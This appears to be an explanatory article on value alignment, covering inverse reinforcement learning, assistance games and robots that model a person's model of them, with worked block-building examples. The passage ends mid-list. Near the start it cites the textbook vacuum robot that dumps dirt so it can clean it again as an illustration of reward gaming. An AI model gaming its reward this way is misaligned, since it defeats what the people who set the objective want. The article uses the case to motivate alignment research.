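# Recursive belief modelling in human-robot value alignment: the robot's model of the human's model of the robot

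## Learning what a person wants when she knows the robot is learning

In human-robot interaction, value alignment means getting a robot to act on what the person it works with wants. Designers rarely manage to write that down in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Many researchers therefore build robots that start out uncertain about the objective and infer it from what people do. But a person who works with such a robot usually knows that it is learning from her, and she may act differently as a result. Recursive belief modelling aims to account for this by having the robot estimate both what she wants and what she thinks it has understood so far.

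A person and a robot arm are at a table with some toy blocks, one of which is already in place. The person wants to build either a tower three blocks high or a row three blocks long, but she does not say which. She puts the second block on top of the first. Most onlookers would now guess the tower. The robot needs a rule for making the same guess and calculating how confident it should be.

### Inferring an objective from behaviour

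Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour, assumes it is optimal or close to it, and searches for the reward function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presents the early algorithms and describes a difficulty that the method still has, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the blocks example, if a third possible shape is a corner, with one block on top and one beside, her move fits the corner as well as the tower.

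Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by giving up on a single answer. Their learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward function and revises the probabilities with each action it sees. Write θ for the objective, b_R for the robot's belief (its probability distribution over possible objectives), s for the current situation and a for what she just did. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

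b_R′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ) · b_R(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The robot works out the right-hand side for each θ and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

The term P(a | s, θ) is the chance that she would do this if θ were what she wanted, and to fill it in the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, a form of a choice rule from psychology and econometrics:

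P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q is the total reward she can expect under θ if she takes action a now and acts sensibly afterwards. She is exponentially more likely to choose actions with higher Q, and β sets how strongly Q affects her choice. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows without limit, she picks only the best action, or chooses evenly among the best if there are several. For values of β in between, she makes mistakes, but those that lose little reward are more common than those that lose a lot.

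Suppose the tower and the row are the only possible goals. Let Q be 1 for a block that belongs in the finished shape and 0 for one that does not, and let β = 1. If she wants the tower, she puts the block on top with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.731. If she wants the row, she does so by mistake with probability 0.269. Suppose also that the robot has seen her build many rows, so it starts with a probability of only 0.2 for the tower. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.146 for the tower and 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.215 for the row, and dividing by their sum raises the tower's probability to 0.40. The robot still favours the row, but much less than before. If she then puts a third block on top, the same update raises the tower's probability to 0.65.

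The result depends heavily on β, which the robot cannot observe. At β = 3, the first block alone would have raised the probability of the tower from 0.2 to 0.83.

The second update, in which the robot treated the third block as fresh evidence of the same kind as the second, rests on a less visible assumption. Ramachandran and Amir justify this kind of update by assuming that the person's way of choosing stays the same over time and does not depend on earlier actions and observations. That is reasonable for someone who builds alone. But suppose that after her second block the arm had started to reach for the end of the row, and that she put the third block on top because she saw it reach. Her move is then partly a reply to the robot, which the formula does not account for.

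Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "demonstration by expert" for the underlying assumption that the person acts as well as she can in isolation, as if no robot existed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, think this assumption is sensible for a self-driving car that learns from ordinary drivers, who have no reason to think about teaching it, but they doubt it when the person knows that the robot needs to learn.

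Another flaw in IRL is that a robot that watches someone in the morning will infer a desire for coffee and adopt it as its own, when it should want *her* to have coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix this by giving the robot one permanent goal, to maximize her reward, and letting it learn over time what that reward is. IRL's assumption that she acts in isolation is harder to fix, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare supplies are and warns about leaving the pot on the heating plate. A learner that expects optimal coffee-making will misread these actions.

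### The assistance game

The proposal in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was to stop treating the person as a source of data and to make her a player. The paper's title, shortened to CIRL, is one name for the resulting game; "assistance game" is the other, and the more common one now. It has these parts:

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R;
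- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible objectives and a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive in full;
- a prior P₀, the probability distribution from which chance draws the starting state and the objective θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

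Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human sees the value drawn from it. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's actions and collect the same reward. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions from what it has seen so far, and the optimal pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a large example in the video game Minecraft. The state is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells containing blocks and two players, who can move, place blocks or break them. The objective θ is a finished house that only the human can see. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies used around ten objectives or fewer. People who built with the resulting assistant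 rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break the others.

That is a success for the framework, but the assistant achieved it without reasoning about what the builder thought the assistant knew. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it against a fixed model of human play, fitted to 18 recorded sessions by five people, with a human helper present in half of the sessions. Anything the assistant learned about how people behave around a helper came from those recordings.

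### Why equal payoffs produce a teacher and a learner

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the game's definition requires neither. The robot's score depends on θ, which it cannot see, so learning about θ helps it score higher. The human's score depends on the robot's next action, which depends on what it believes, so she gains by moving its belief towards the truth. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with a single exchange per round, in which she acts, the assistant responds and both receive the reward. Even there, each of her actions both earns reward and signals what she wants, and the best action for one purpose may be bad for the other.

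Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which we can calculate the value of the signal. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the outset. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that assumes she is acting as a lone expert would learn from this only that θ is below one half. It would take the midpoint of that range, 0.25, as its estimate and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own output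 and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Two staples followed by ninety are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. These are equal at θ = 41/92, and by symmetry the other break-even point is 51/92, so she should make one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. A lone expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. The robot still assumes it is watching a lone expert, so it becomes certain that θ is 0.5 when θ could be anywhere in that band. The error is harmless here because 50 of each is the right response on average across the band, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

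They also ran a simulation on a grid with areas of higher and lower reward. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time while the robot watched, then the robot acted alone from a random starting point. When the human acted as an expert would alone, she went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. When she chose her route to inform the robot, she visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 random objectives, the robot did better on every measure after informative routes than after expert ones, including how much reward it later missed.

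This shows that teaching helps when the teacher is a program that can compute a good lesson. There is some evidence that people teach too. Milli and Dragan reuse data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which sixty online participants moved through small grids where each colour of tile was either safe or carried a penalty. Some played only for their own points. Others were told that a learner would watch their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. People in that group were more likely to step on several safe colours and to loop repeatedly over safe tiles, which doesn't help with navigation but makes sense as a way to show a learner which colours are safe. The participants believed that the learner was another person, so the result applies to robots only if people treat a learning robot similarly.

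### What each player has to know about the other

In game theory, a *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward against a given policy of the other player. If she acts like a lone expert, the robot's best response is to infer θ by IRL and act on the average estimate. But in the office-supplies example, her best response to a robot that runs IRL is to stop acting like a lone expert. Each time the robot adapts perfectly to her old behaviour, it can give her a reason to change that behaviour.

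A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the full state of the world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot lost in an office building. The robot keeps a probability for each place it might be, and updates these probabilities after each movement and each glimpse of a corridor. Almost every action both changes the world and provides information, so POMDPs do not treat these as separate kinds of action. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and walking into a dead end is informative. If the person's policy is fixed, an assistance game is a POMDP for the robot. The hidden part of the state is θ instead of a location, and the robot observes her actions instead of corridors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that even the two-player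 problem reduces to a single POMDP, provided that the players can agree on their policies before she learns θ.

That proviso leads to the idea of *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has privately heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows, but as soon as one student says it aloud, all of them know that the others know. In an assistance game the prior is common knowledge. If the robot's way of updating is too, the human can calculate the robot's belief b_R at every step and choose her actions based on it.

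In practice, a person does not know the robot's prior. The owner of a kitchen robot, for example, doesn't know its prior over recipes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, point out that rationality and advance coordination are substantial assumptions to make about people, and that without them each belief requires another belief about it. The robot needs a belief about her objective. She needs a belief about that belief to predict the robot, and the robot needs a belief about hers to interpret her, with no natural place to stop.

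In an example from Milli and Dragan, the same action leads a robot to different conclusions depending on whether it thinks a person is trying to teach it. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed and is trying to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too. It starts with a probability of 1/2 that it is, then sees her take the pavement. If the robot assumes that she is simply going to her destination, and would use grass or pavement equally often when both are allowed, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes that she is walking for its benefit, it expects her to cross the grass whenever that is allowed, so seeing her on the pavement lowers the probability to zero. If she chooses her actions with the robot's beliefs in mind, what must the robot assume about her to interpret them correctly?

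## What it means for a robot to model the human's model of it

To interpret her walk along the pavement, the robot had to assume something about what she expected it to conclude. This assumption is the robot's belief about her belief about the robot's belief.

Take the blocks again. One block is on the table, and she wants either a tower or a row. Last week she and the arm built towers together. Since then the arm's camera has caught her building rows with a friend, which she doesn't know, and its probability for the tower has fallen to 0.4. She does not think of the arm as holding probabilities. To her it expects either the tower or the row, and she is 80% sure that it expects the tower. The chain is then:

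- the robot's belief, b_R: the probability it gives to each objective, here 0.4 for the tower and 0.6 for the row;
- her estimate of the robot's belief, b_H(b_R): what she thinks it believes, here an 80% chance that it expects the tower;
- the robot's belief about her estimate, b_R(b_H(b_R)): how likely it finds each thing that she might think. It may be certain that she is at 80%, or it may allow for her having noticed the camera.

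A second-order model is the robot's model of the human's model of the robot. Its core is the robot's belief about the human's estimate of the robot.

Psychologists call the general ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others *theory of mind*. Lemaignan, Dillenbourg and Braboszcz, in *Mutual Modelling in Robotics*, describe a test of it for children. John puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves the room. Mary moves it to a toy chest, and John sees her do it, but she does not see him. The children are asked where Mary thinks John will look. The correct answer is the drawer, although John knows the bar is in the toy chest. In one study 82% of forty children, about nine years old on average, got it right. The robot is in John's position. If Mary then came to tell him where the chocolate was, he would understand why only if he knew that she thought he didn't know.

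Few robots can model a human's model of them. In *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*, Tavella, Manzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the main computational models and found that most research had stopped at inferring what another agent wants or believes about the world.

### What she may be right or wrong about

The human's model of the robot may include more than the robot's beliefs, and she can be right about those beliefs but wrong about the rest. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) divides the description of any agent into its belief and its *frame*, which covers everything else: the actions it can take, their effects, what its sensors detect, its goals, and how it weighs the future.

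Suppose a person thinks that a robot arm cannot lift a block to the third level. She will put the third block there herself, whatever she thinks the arm expects. If the robot interprets this as a correction of its beliefs, it misunderstands her, because she was working around a limit she thought it had on its abilities.

She may also be wrong about how the robot draws inferences. On the lawn, she may think the robot is literal and assumes she is simply walking to her destination, so she expects it to end up at 1/3. If the robot is pragmatic and assumes she is teaching it, it ends up at zero. Her estimate is then wrong by the time she arrives, even though it was exactly right when she set out and she has seen everything the robot has.

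*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) models human teachers who can be wrong about how a learner learns. In its task, which was later tried on volunteers, a person teaches a software agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red in one and blue in the other. Some of the modelled teachers judge by resemblance and assume that the learner does too. They keep placing red and blue cards, which look like the rule, and neglect the cards that would show the learner that number and shape don't matter. The paper treats this mistake about what the teacher's own actions teach separately from a bias in how she interprets the learner's replies.

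### Modelling her estimate without being unsure of it

A robot may need to reason about how the human predicts its behavior even when it is certain what she thinks it believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies standard assistance games, in which the human and the robot share a prior, so both can calculate the robot's belief at every step for any given human policy.

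Their robot still has to simulate her simulating it. It works through a sequence of imagined players, which they label with a letter and a level:

- H0 is a person who builds as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that infers the objective on the assumption that she is H0.
- H2 is a person who, for each move open to her, works out what R1 would conclude and do next, and favours the moves that get useful help.
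- R3 is the robot itself, which infers the objective on the assumption that she is H2.

R3 has to do this for the moves she did not make as well as for the one she did. What R3 can infer from her move depends on how attractive the other moves looked to her, which in turn depends on how she expected the robot to respond to them. In the lawn example, the probability fell to zero because she would have crossed the grass if she could.

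This is *second-order modelling*. It differs from *second-order uncertainty*, in which the robot spreads its probability over several things that she might think it believes. This uncertainty arises when the two have seen different things, or when she doesn't know what the robot assumed at the start. The arm that filmed her unnoticed may well face it, but R3 never does. The uncertainty is harmless if she builds as if alone, because her estimate of the robot's beliefs then doesn't affect what she does, and the robot can infer her objective just as well without knowing that estimate. It causes problems when she acts on an estimate that the robot doesn't know.

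H2 is correct about the prior but expects to work with R1, when she is actually working with R3. R3 models her as mistaken about how it draws inferences. One could add an H4 who expects R3, then an R5, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this would change nothing for the class of games they study, because H2 and R3 are already an optimal pair.

### Why the chain need not go on forever

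Once the robot is uncertain about the human's estimate of it, she may wonder what the robot believes about that estimate, and the robot may wonder what she thinks it believes. Economists met the same problem with firms. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the slow progress of the theory of such games. In his example, two competitors set prices, and neither knows the other's exact costs or how much of its own cost information the other has found out.

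Harsanyi's solution was to imagine that chance first draws each firm's costs and how much each firm learns about the other. Each firm sees only its own draws, but both know the probabilities of all of them. Harsanyi calls a player's private information its *type*, which covers both what the player wants and what it knows. All the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs then follow from one probability distribution, so nobody has to write them down separately.

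The blocks show how. Say that chance decides both what she wants and whether the arm's camera caught her building rows, with these probabilities:

| | Camera caught her | Camera did not |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the tower | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| She wants the row | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A robot that caught her uses only the left column of the table and gives the tower a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A robot that did not catch her gives it 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. She uses only the table row for her own goal. If she wants the tower, there is a 1/3 chance that the camera caught her, so she thinks the robot's probability for the tower is 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.8 with probability 2/3. If she wants the row, she gives those two values probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. A robot that caught her therefore gives a probability of 0.4 to her having the first of these beliefs and 0.6 to her having the second. She can work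 that out too, and the reasoning can continue to any depth using only the four probabilities in the table.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* defines a game as having a *common prior* if every type's belief can be derived from a single distribution by conditioning on that type. Mertens and Zamir showed in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis* that some set of types exists for every hierarchy of beliefs people might hold, because a player's entire infinite hierarchy can serve as its type, with no further level outside it. They also showed that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind.

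The common prior is the weak point for a household robot. In the table above, her beliefs can be wrong on a given day, but they are right on average. When she wants the tower, she suspects the camera one time in three, and one time in three she is right. A person who never suspects the camera fits neither this table nor any other in which it sometimes catches her. Harsanyi extended his theory to players whose beliefs do not share a source, but that extension gives up the single distribution that kept the theory simple.

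The other difficulty is depth of reasoning. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, points out that standard types treat players as if they could reason through infinitely many levels of belief, and generalises them to allow for players who stop at a finite level, as people plainly do.

### The interactive POMDP

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the chain off at a chosen depth and describe everything from one agent's point of view, without a common prior. Recursive reasoning of this kind predates their work. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) treats it as one of seven main families of agent-modelling methods and cites formulations from 1986 and 1991. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's contribution was to put the models of other agents inside a POMDP, where an agent can revise them with every observation. For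 a robot and one person, their construction, the *interactive POMDP* or I-POMDP, works as follows.

1. In an ordinary POMDP the hidden state is a fact about the physical world. The robot now tracks an *interactive state*, which is a pair: a physical state and a model of the person.
2. A model of the person can be a plain rule, such as "chooses at random", which attributes no thoughts to her. Or it can be a type in roughly Harsanyi's sense, made up of a belief and a frame, together with the assumption that she acts rationally given both.
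3. If her belief includes a model of the robot, that model may include a model of her. To stop this, the construction starts at the bottom. At level 0 an agent has beliefs about the physical world only and treats what others do as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about the other's level-0 model. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on up to the chosen level.
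4. No agent can observe another's model or alter it directly. The robot can change what she thinks of it only by doing something that she notices.

Rewards may depend on the whole interactive state, though Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expected them usually to depend only on the physical part. An assistance robot is an exception if its designer includes the human's objective in her frame, as part of her preferences, because the robot's reward then depends directly on part of its model of her.

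Each level adds a good deal to what the robot has to represent. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, use a game with two doors, a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent's level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Its level-1 belief needs a curve for each position of the tiger, showing how likely each value of the *other* agent's number is. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves. They prove that no general computable representation can assign a probability to every possible curve, so in practice researchers restrict beliefs to families with a limited number of parameters. Planning with these beliefs is even harder than representing them.

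The recursion level also limits what the robot can foresee, so a person who reasons more deeply than its model allows can still surprise it.

Updating an interactive belief differs from the ordinary Bayesian update in two ways. The robot must predict the human's action from its model of her, and it must also work out how her observations change that model. In the tiger game, two agents listen for growls, and each hears the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose both start with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If one hears a growl on the left, its belief rises to 0.85. It also infers, without any communication between them, that the other has made the same update with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

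Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz split the update into a prediction and a correction. When a robot and a person take turns and both see the blocks, it reduces to:

b′(θ, m′) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ, m′) · Σ_m P(m′ | m, a_R) · b(θ, m)

Here m is her model of the robot, a_R is the robot's last action and a_H is her reply. The sum is the prediction, which takes each model she might have had and computes how likely she is to have moved from it to m′ after the robot's action, given what she may or may not have noticed. The factor in front corrects the prediction by weighting each combination by how well it explains her reply. The general formula has further factors for agents who cannot see the world or each other's actions clearly.

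### One update by hand

The robot starts with a probability of 0.4 for the tower and is certain that the human is 80% confident that it expects the tower. Because it favours the row, it begins to reach for the spot beside the block, then stops. It assigns a probability of 0.75 to her having been looking.

Suppose she thinks that an arm expecting a row would make such a reach with probability 0.8, and one expecting a tower with probability 0.05. If she was looking, Bayes' rule lowers her probability that the arm expects a tower from 0.8 to (0.8 × 0.05)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. If she was looking away, it stays at 0.8. The robot now has two candidate models of her, one in which she saw the reach and one in which she missed it. Whether she was looking is independent of what she wants, so the robot completes its prediction by multiplying the probabilities. "Wants the tower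 and saw the reach" gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the other three combinations follow in the same way.

She then either places the next block herself or leaves it to the arm. A block in the right place is worth 1 to her and one in the wrong place is worth 0. The effort of placing it herself takes away 0.5, so that option is worth 0.5. Leaving it to the arm is worth the probability she gives to the arm getting it right, which is 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the case. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi would have her always take the better option, but the Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes. With β = 5, she leaves the block to the arm with probability 0.818 when she gives it a 0.8 chance of getting it right, and 0.182 when she gives it a 0.2 chance.

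She leaves it to the arm.

| She wants | The reach | Before her reply | Chance of this reply | Product | After her reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | Saw it | 0.30 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.103 |
| Tower | Missed it | 0.10 | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0.154 |
| Row | Saw it | 0.45 | 0.818 | 0.368 | 0.692 |
| Row | Missed it | 0.15 | 0.182 | 0.027 | 0.051 |

The products add up to 0.532, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The tower's probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.26 because she probably saw the arm reach for the row and did nothing.

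The result of this update depends heavily on what the robot believes about her model of it. The probability of the tower would have fallen to 0.13 if the robot had been sure that she saw the reach, and risen to 0.75 if it had been sure that she missed it, since she would then have been happy to leave the block to an arm she believed was building a tower. A robot that models her as building alone can learn nothing from the episode, because its model includes no arm that she could leave the block to.

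The robot also has to keep the whole last column. Suppose it stored only the totals, 0.26 for the tower and 0.79 for her having seen the reach. If she then mentioned that she had been reading a message at the time, the robot would know that she had missed the reach but would have no basis for revising the 0.26. With the full column, it can raise the probability of the tower to 0.154/(0.154 + 0.051), or 0.75.

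### The numbering schemes

Papers number the players in this chain differently, so the same label can refer to different robots. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use R1 for the literal robot, while Milli and Dragan use it for the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan number both humans and robots from zero and define each robot as the best response to the human with the same number. They also note that the literal pair need not be at level 0, because their results hold if it starts higher. Callaghan and colleagues count orders of theory of mind, which they define as I-POMDP levels.

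| Player | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Milli and Dragan | Order of theory of mind, as in Callaghan and colleagues | I-POMDP level if the objective is part of her frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | H0 | H0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal robot | R1 | R0 | 0 (or 1, with the same result) | 1 |
| Pedagogic human | H2 | H1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pragmatic robot | R3 | R1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two columns differ because of where they put the objective. In the card task, the objective is the sorting rule that the learner is trying to find out, and it is part of the state of the world. A rule names one of four features (colour, fill, number or shape) and assigns two of its three values to the bins, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rules. A learner of order 0 keeps a probability for each rule. A learner of order 1 also models the teacher's belief about the rule. But the teacher knows the rule, so for each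 of the 24 rules she can hold only one belief, and the learner ends up with the same 24 probabilities, updated in the same way. Callaghan and colleagues therefore left the first-order learner out of their comparisons. That learner would be useful if the teacher could be mistaken about the rule.

If the designer instead makes the objective part of the human's frame, a level-0 robot cannot learn what the human wants, because its beliefs cover only the physical world and it treats her actions as noise. The robot then becomes a literal robot only at level 1, and every later player moves up one level.

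Two older conventions also give the higher numbers. Harsanyi calls a player's belief about the other player's payoffs a first-order expectation. The robot's belief about the human's payoffs is therefore first-order, her estimate of that belief is second-order, and the robot's belief about her estimate is third-order. Verbrugge and Mol, whose definitions Lemaignan and colleagues quote, count attributing a desire to someone as first-order theory of mind. By their count, a robot that infers what the human wants has first-order theory of mind, and the pragmatic robot has third-order.

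## A worked example of why one more level of reasoning helps

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the literal and the pragmatic robot in a game small enough to work out by hand. A person and a robot take turns building one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which. The robot learns nothing from her first block, because both shapes start with a block and she doesn't mind where on the table it stands. Both shapes need a block above the first and a block beside it, so the robot can safely put the second block on top. Each player then has one block left, to place either on top or at the side. Shape A needs both at the side, and shape L needs one at the side and one on top.

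A block in the right place earns 1 and a block in the wrong place loses 1. Both players receive the total:

| Her block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

She moves first, and the robot sees her move before it replies. Before she moves, the robot assigns probability b = 0.2 to A.

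### The ceiling on literal inference

The literal robot asks what someone would do if she were building alone. To build A she has to put the next block at the side. To build L she can place the two blocks in either order, so she is equally likely to start with either. A block at the side therefore has a likelihood of 1 under A and 1/2 under L, and Bayes' rule gives

b′ = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

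After a side block, the robot's probability of A rises from 0.2 to 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. If p is this probability, the robot earns 2p on average by putting its own block at the side and 2(1 − p) by putting it on top. At p = 1/3 those are 0.67 and 1.33, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes L. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot rules out A and puts its own block at the side. This also finishes L, so a person who wants A can't get it with either move.

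Assuming that she is more rational would not help. The 1/3 already assumes that she never makes a mistake when building alone, and allowing for mistakes makes a side block weaker evidence for A. The ceiling 2b/(1 + b) is above one half only if b was already above 1/3.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove the same kind of limit for any number of goals. As her β grows without bound, the literal robot's belief after an action a tends to

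b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) / n(θ) if a is among the best actions for θ, and 0 otherwise,

where n(θ) is the number of best actions for someone pursuing θ alone. If a is among the best actions for two goals that both started with some probability, neither can reach 1. With two goals, let k be the number of best actions for the goal she has and m the number for the rival. When all k also suit the rival, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)), and the prior b has to exceed k/(k + m) for it to pass one half. In the block game k = 1 and m = 2. L has no such ceiling, because a block on top is a mistake under A and so rules A out.

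The ceiling depends on what counts as one action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat a block on any of the four sides of the stack as the same move. If they counted the sides separately, A would have four best actions and L five. A side block would then raise the probability of A from 0.2 to only 0.24, and the literal robot would still favour L for any prior on A below 4/9. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for grouping the sides. When people saw a grid with two equally good routes around an obstacle, 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann rule, which treats every route as a separate option, predicted that only 23% would go left, but 41% did.

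### What a teaching person would do

The pragmatic robot assumes that the human chooses her move by imagining how a literal robot would respond. The imagined robot follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so it usually makes the better reply but sometimes the worse one.

If she puts her block at the side, the imagined robot values a side block at 0.67 and a top block at 1.33, as above. It therefore puts its block at the side with probability 1/(1 + e^0.67) = 0.339. If she puts hers on top, it is sure of L, so a side block is worth 2 and a top block 0, and it wrongly adds another on top with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. Multiplying these probabilities by the rewards gives the value of each move to her:

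| | She puts her block at the side | She puts her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 2 × 0.339 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.119 = −0.24 |
| She wants L | 2 × 0.661 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.881 = 1.76 |

If she were building L alone, either move would be equally good. With the robot, she prefers the top block because it leaves the imagined robot certain of her goal, whereas a side block leaves it only two-thirds sure and so more likely to slip. If she wants A, she needs the imagined robot to slip, because it intends to build L whatever she does. A slip after a side block completes A, while a slip after a top block puts two blocks in the wrong place.

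If she chooses between these values with β = 5, she puts her block at the side with probability 0.990 if she wants A and 0.100 if she wants L. The pragmatic robot uses these probabilities as its likelihoods. After a side block it computes 0.2 × 0.990 = 0.198 for A and 0.8 × 0.100 = 0.080 for L, so its probability that she wants A rises from 0.2 to 0.71. It puts its own block at the side, and she gets A. A top block would have lowered the probability of A to about 0.003. As her β grows, the robot's probability of A after a side block tends to 1.

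The robot's best reply to a top block is also a side block, because that completes L. So the pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever she does, and her move decides the shape. The literal robot responds to her move, but always by completing L. A robot hard-wired to play "side" would do as well here as one that models the human's model of it. The extra reasoning lets the robot work out that reply from the rewards, which would matter more in a game where different goals need different replies.

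If the robot's prior is right on average, the literal robot earns 2 in the 80% of cases where she wants L and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.6. The pragmatic robot averages 1.84 with a person who teaches at β = 5, and 2 if she never errs. If she never errs, the gain is 2b for any prior probability b of A below 1/3. Above 1/3 there is no gain, because the literal robot answers a side block with a side block, and someone who anticipates that can already get either shape. With the pragmatic robot, someone who wants L but isn't trying to teach would start at the side half the time and end up with A. Milli and Dragan analyse this kind of mismatch in general.

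### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that an action has *pedagogic leverage* toward a goal if it is a best action for a pedagogic human with that goal and none of the best actions for that goal is also best for another goal. A perfectly rational teacher would take such an action only if she had that goal, so the pragmatic robot becomes certain of the goal as soon as it sees the action.

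They call a game *action-separable*, from a given state and prior, if it meets two conditions:

- Every goal has at least one action with leverage, so that no action is best for two goals.
- Teaching is free. For every goal, each such action followed by the best reply earns as much as the pair could have earned had the robot known the goal all along.

The block game meets both conditions. Choosing side twice earns 2 under A, choosing top and then side earns 2 under L, and no pair of moves earns more. The office-supplies game does not meet both, because informing the robot can reduce the human's own output.

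The theorem is that in an action-separable game, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot are an optimal pair once both are perfectly rational. The robot learns the human's goal from her first action, so from then on they play as well as a pair with no uncertainty. She gives up no reward by taking that action, so their total reward equals what such a pair would have received from the start, and no pair can do better. Since they share the reward, neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

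However, if every goal needs its own action, one move can't distinguish more goals than there are moves. The block game has two goals and two moves. The Minecraft assistant faced far more possible houses than there are moves, so no first block could identify a single house. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the case where one action is best for several goals "split leverage" and leave it to future work. Teaching then has to continue over several moves, which is the setting that Fisac and colleagues study.

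Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions and finds the robot's policy in the same pass:

1. For each goal, find the best actions for a person working alone.
2. For each action open to her, compute the literal robot's belief after it, using the limit formula above, and the probabilities of that robot's slightly noisy replies. The designer sets the noise.
3. Average the pair's reward over those replies to get the value of each action to her under each goal.
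4. For each goal, collect her most valuable actions. Stop and report failure if one of them already belongs to another goal, or if even the best reply to it falls short of what the pair could earn with the goal known.
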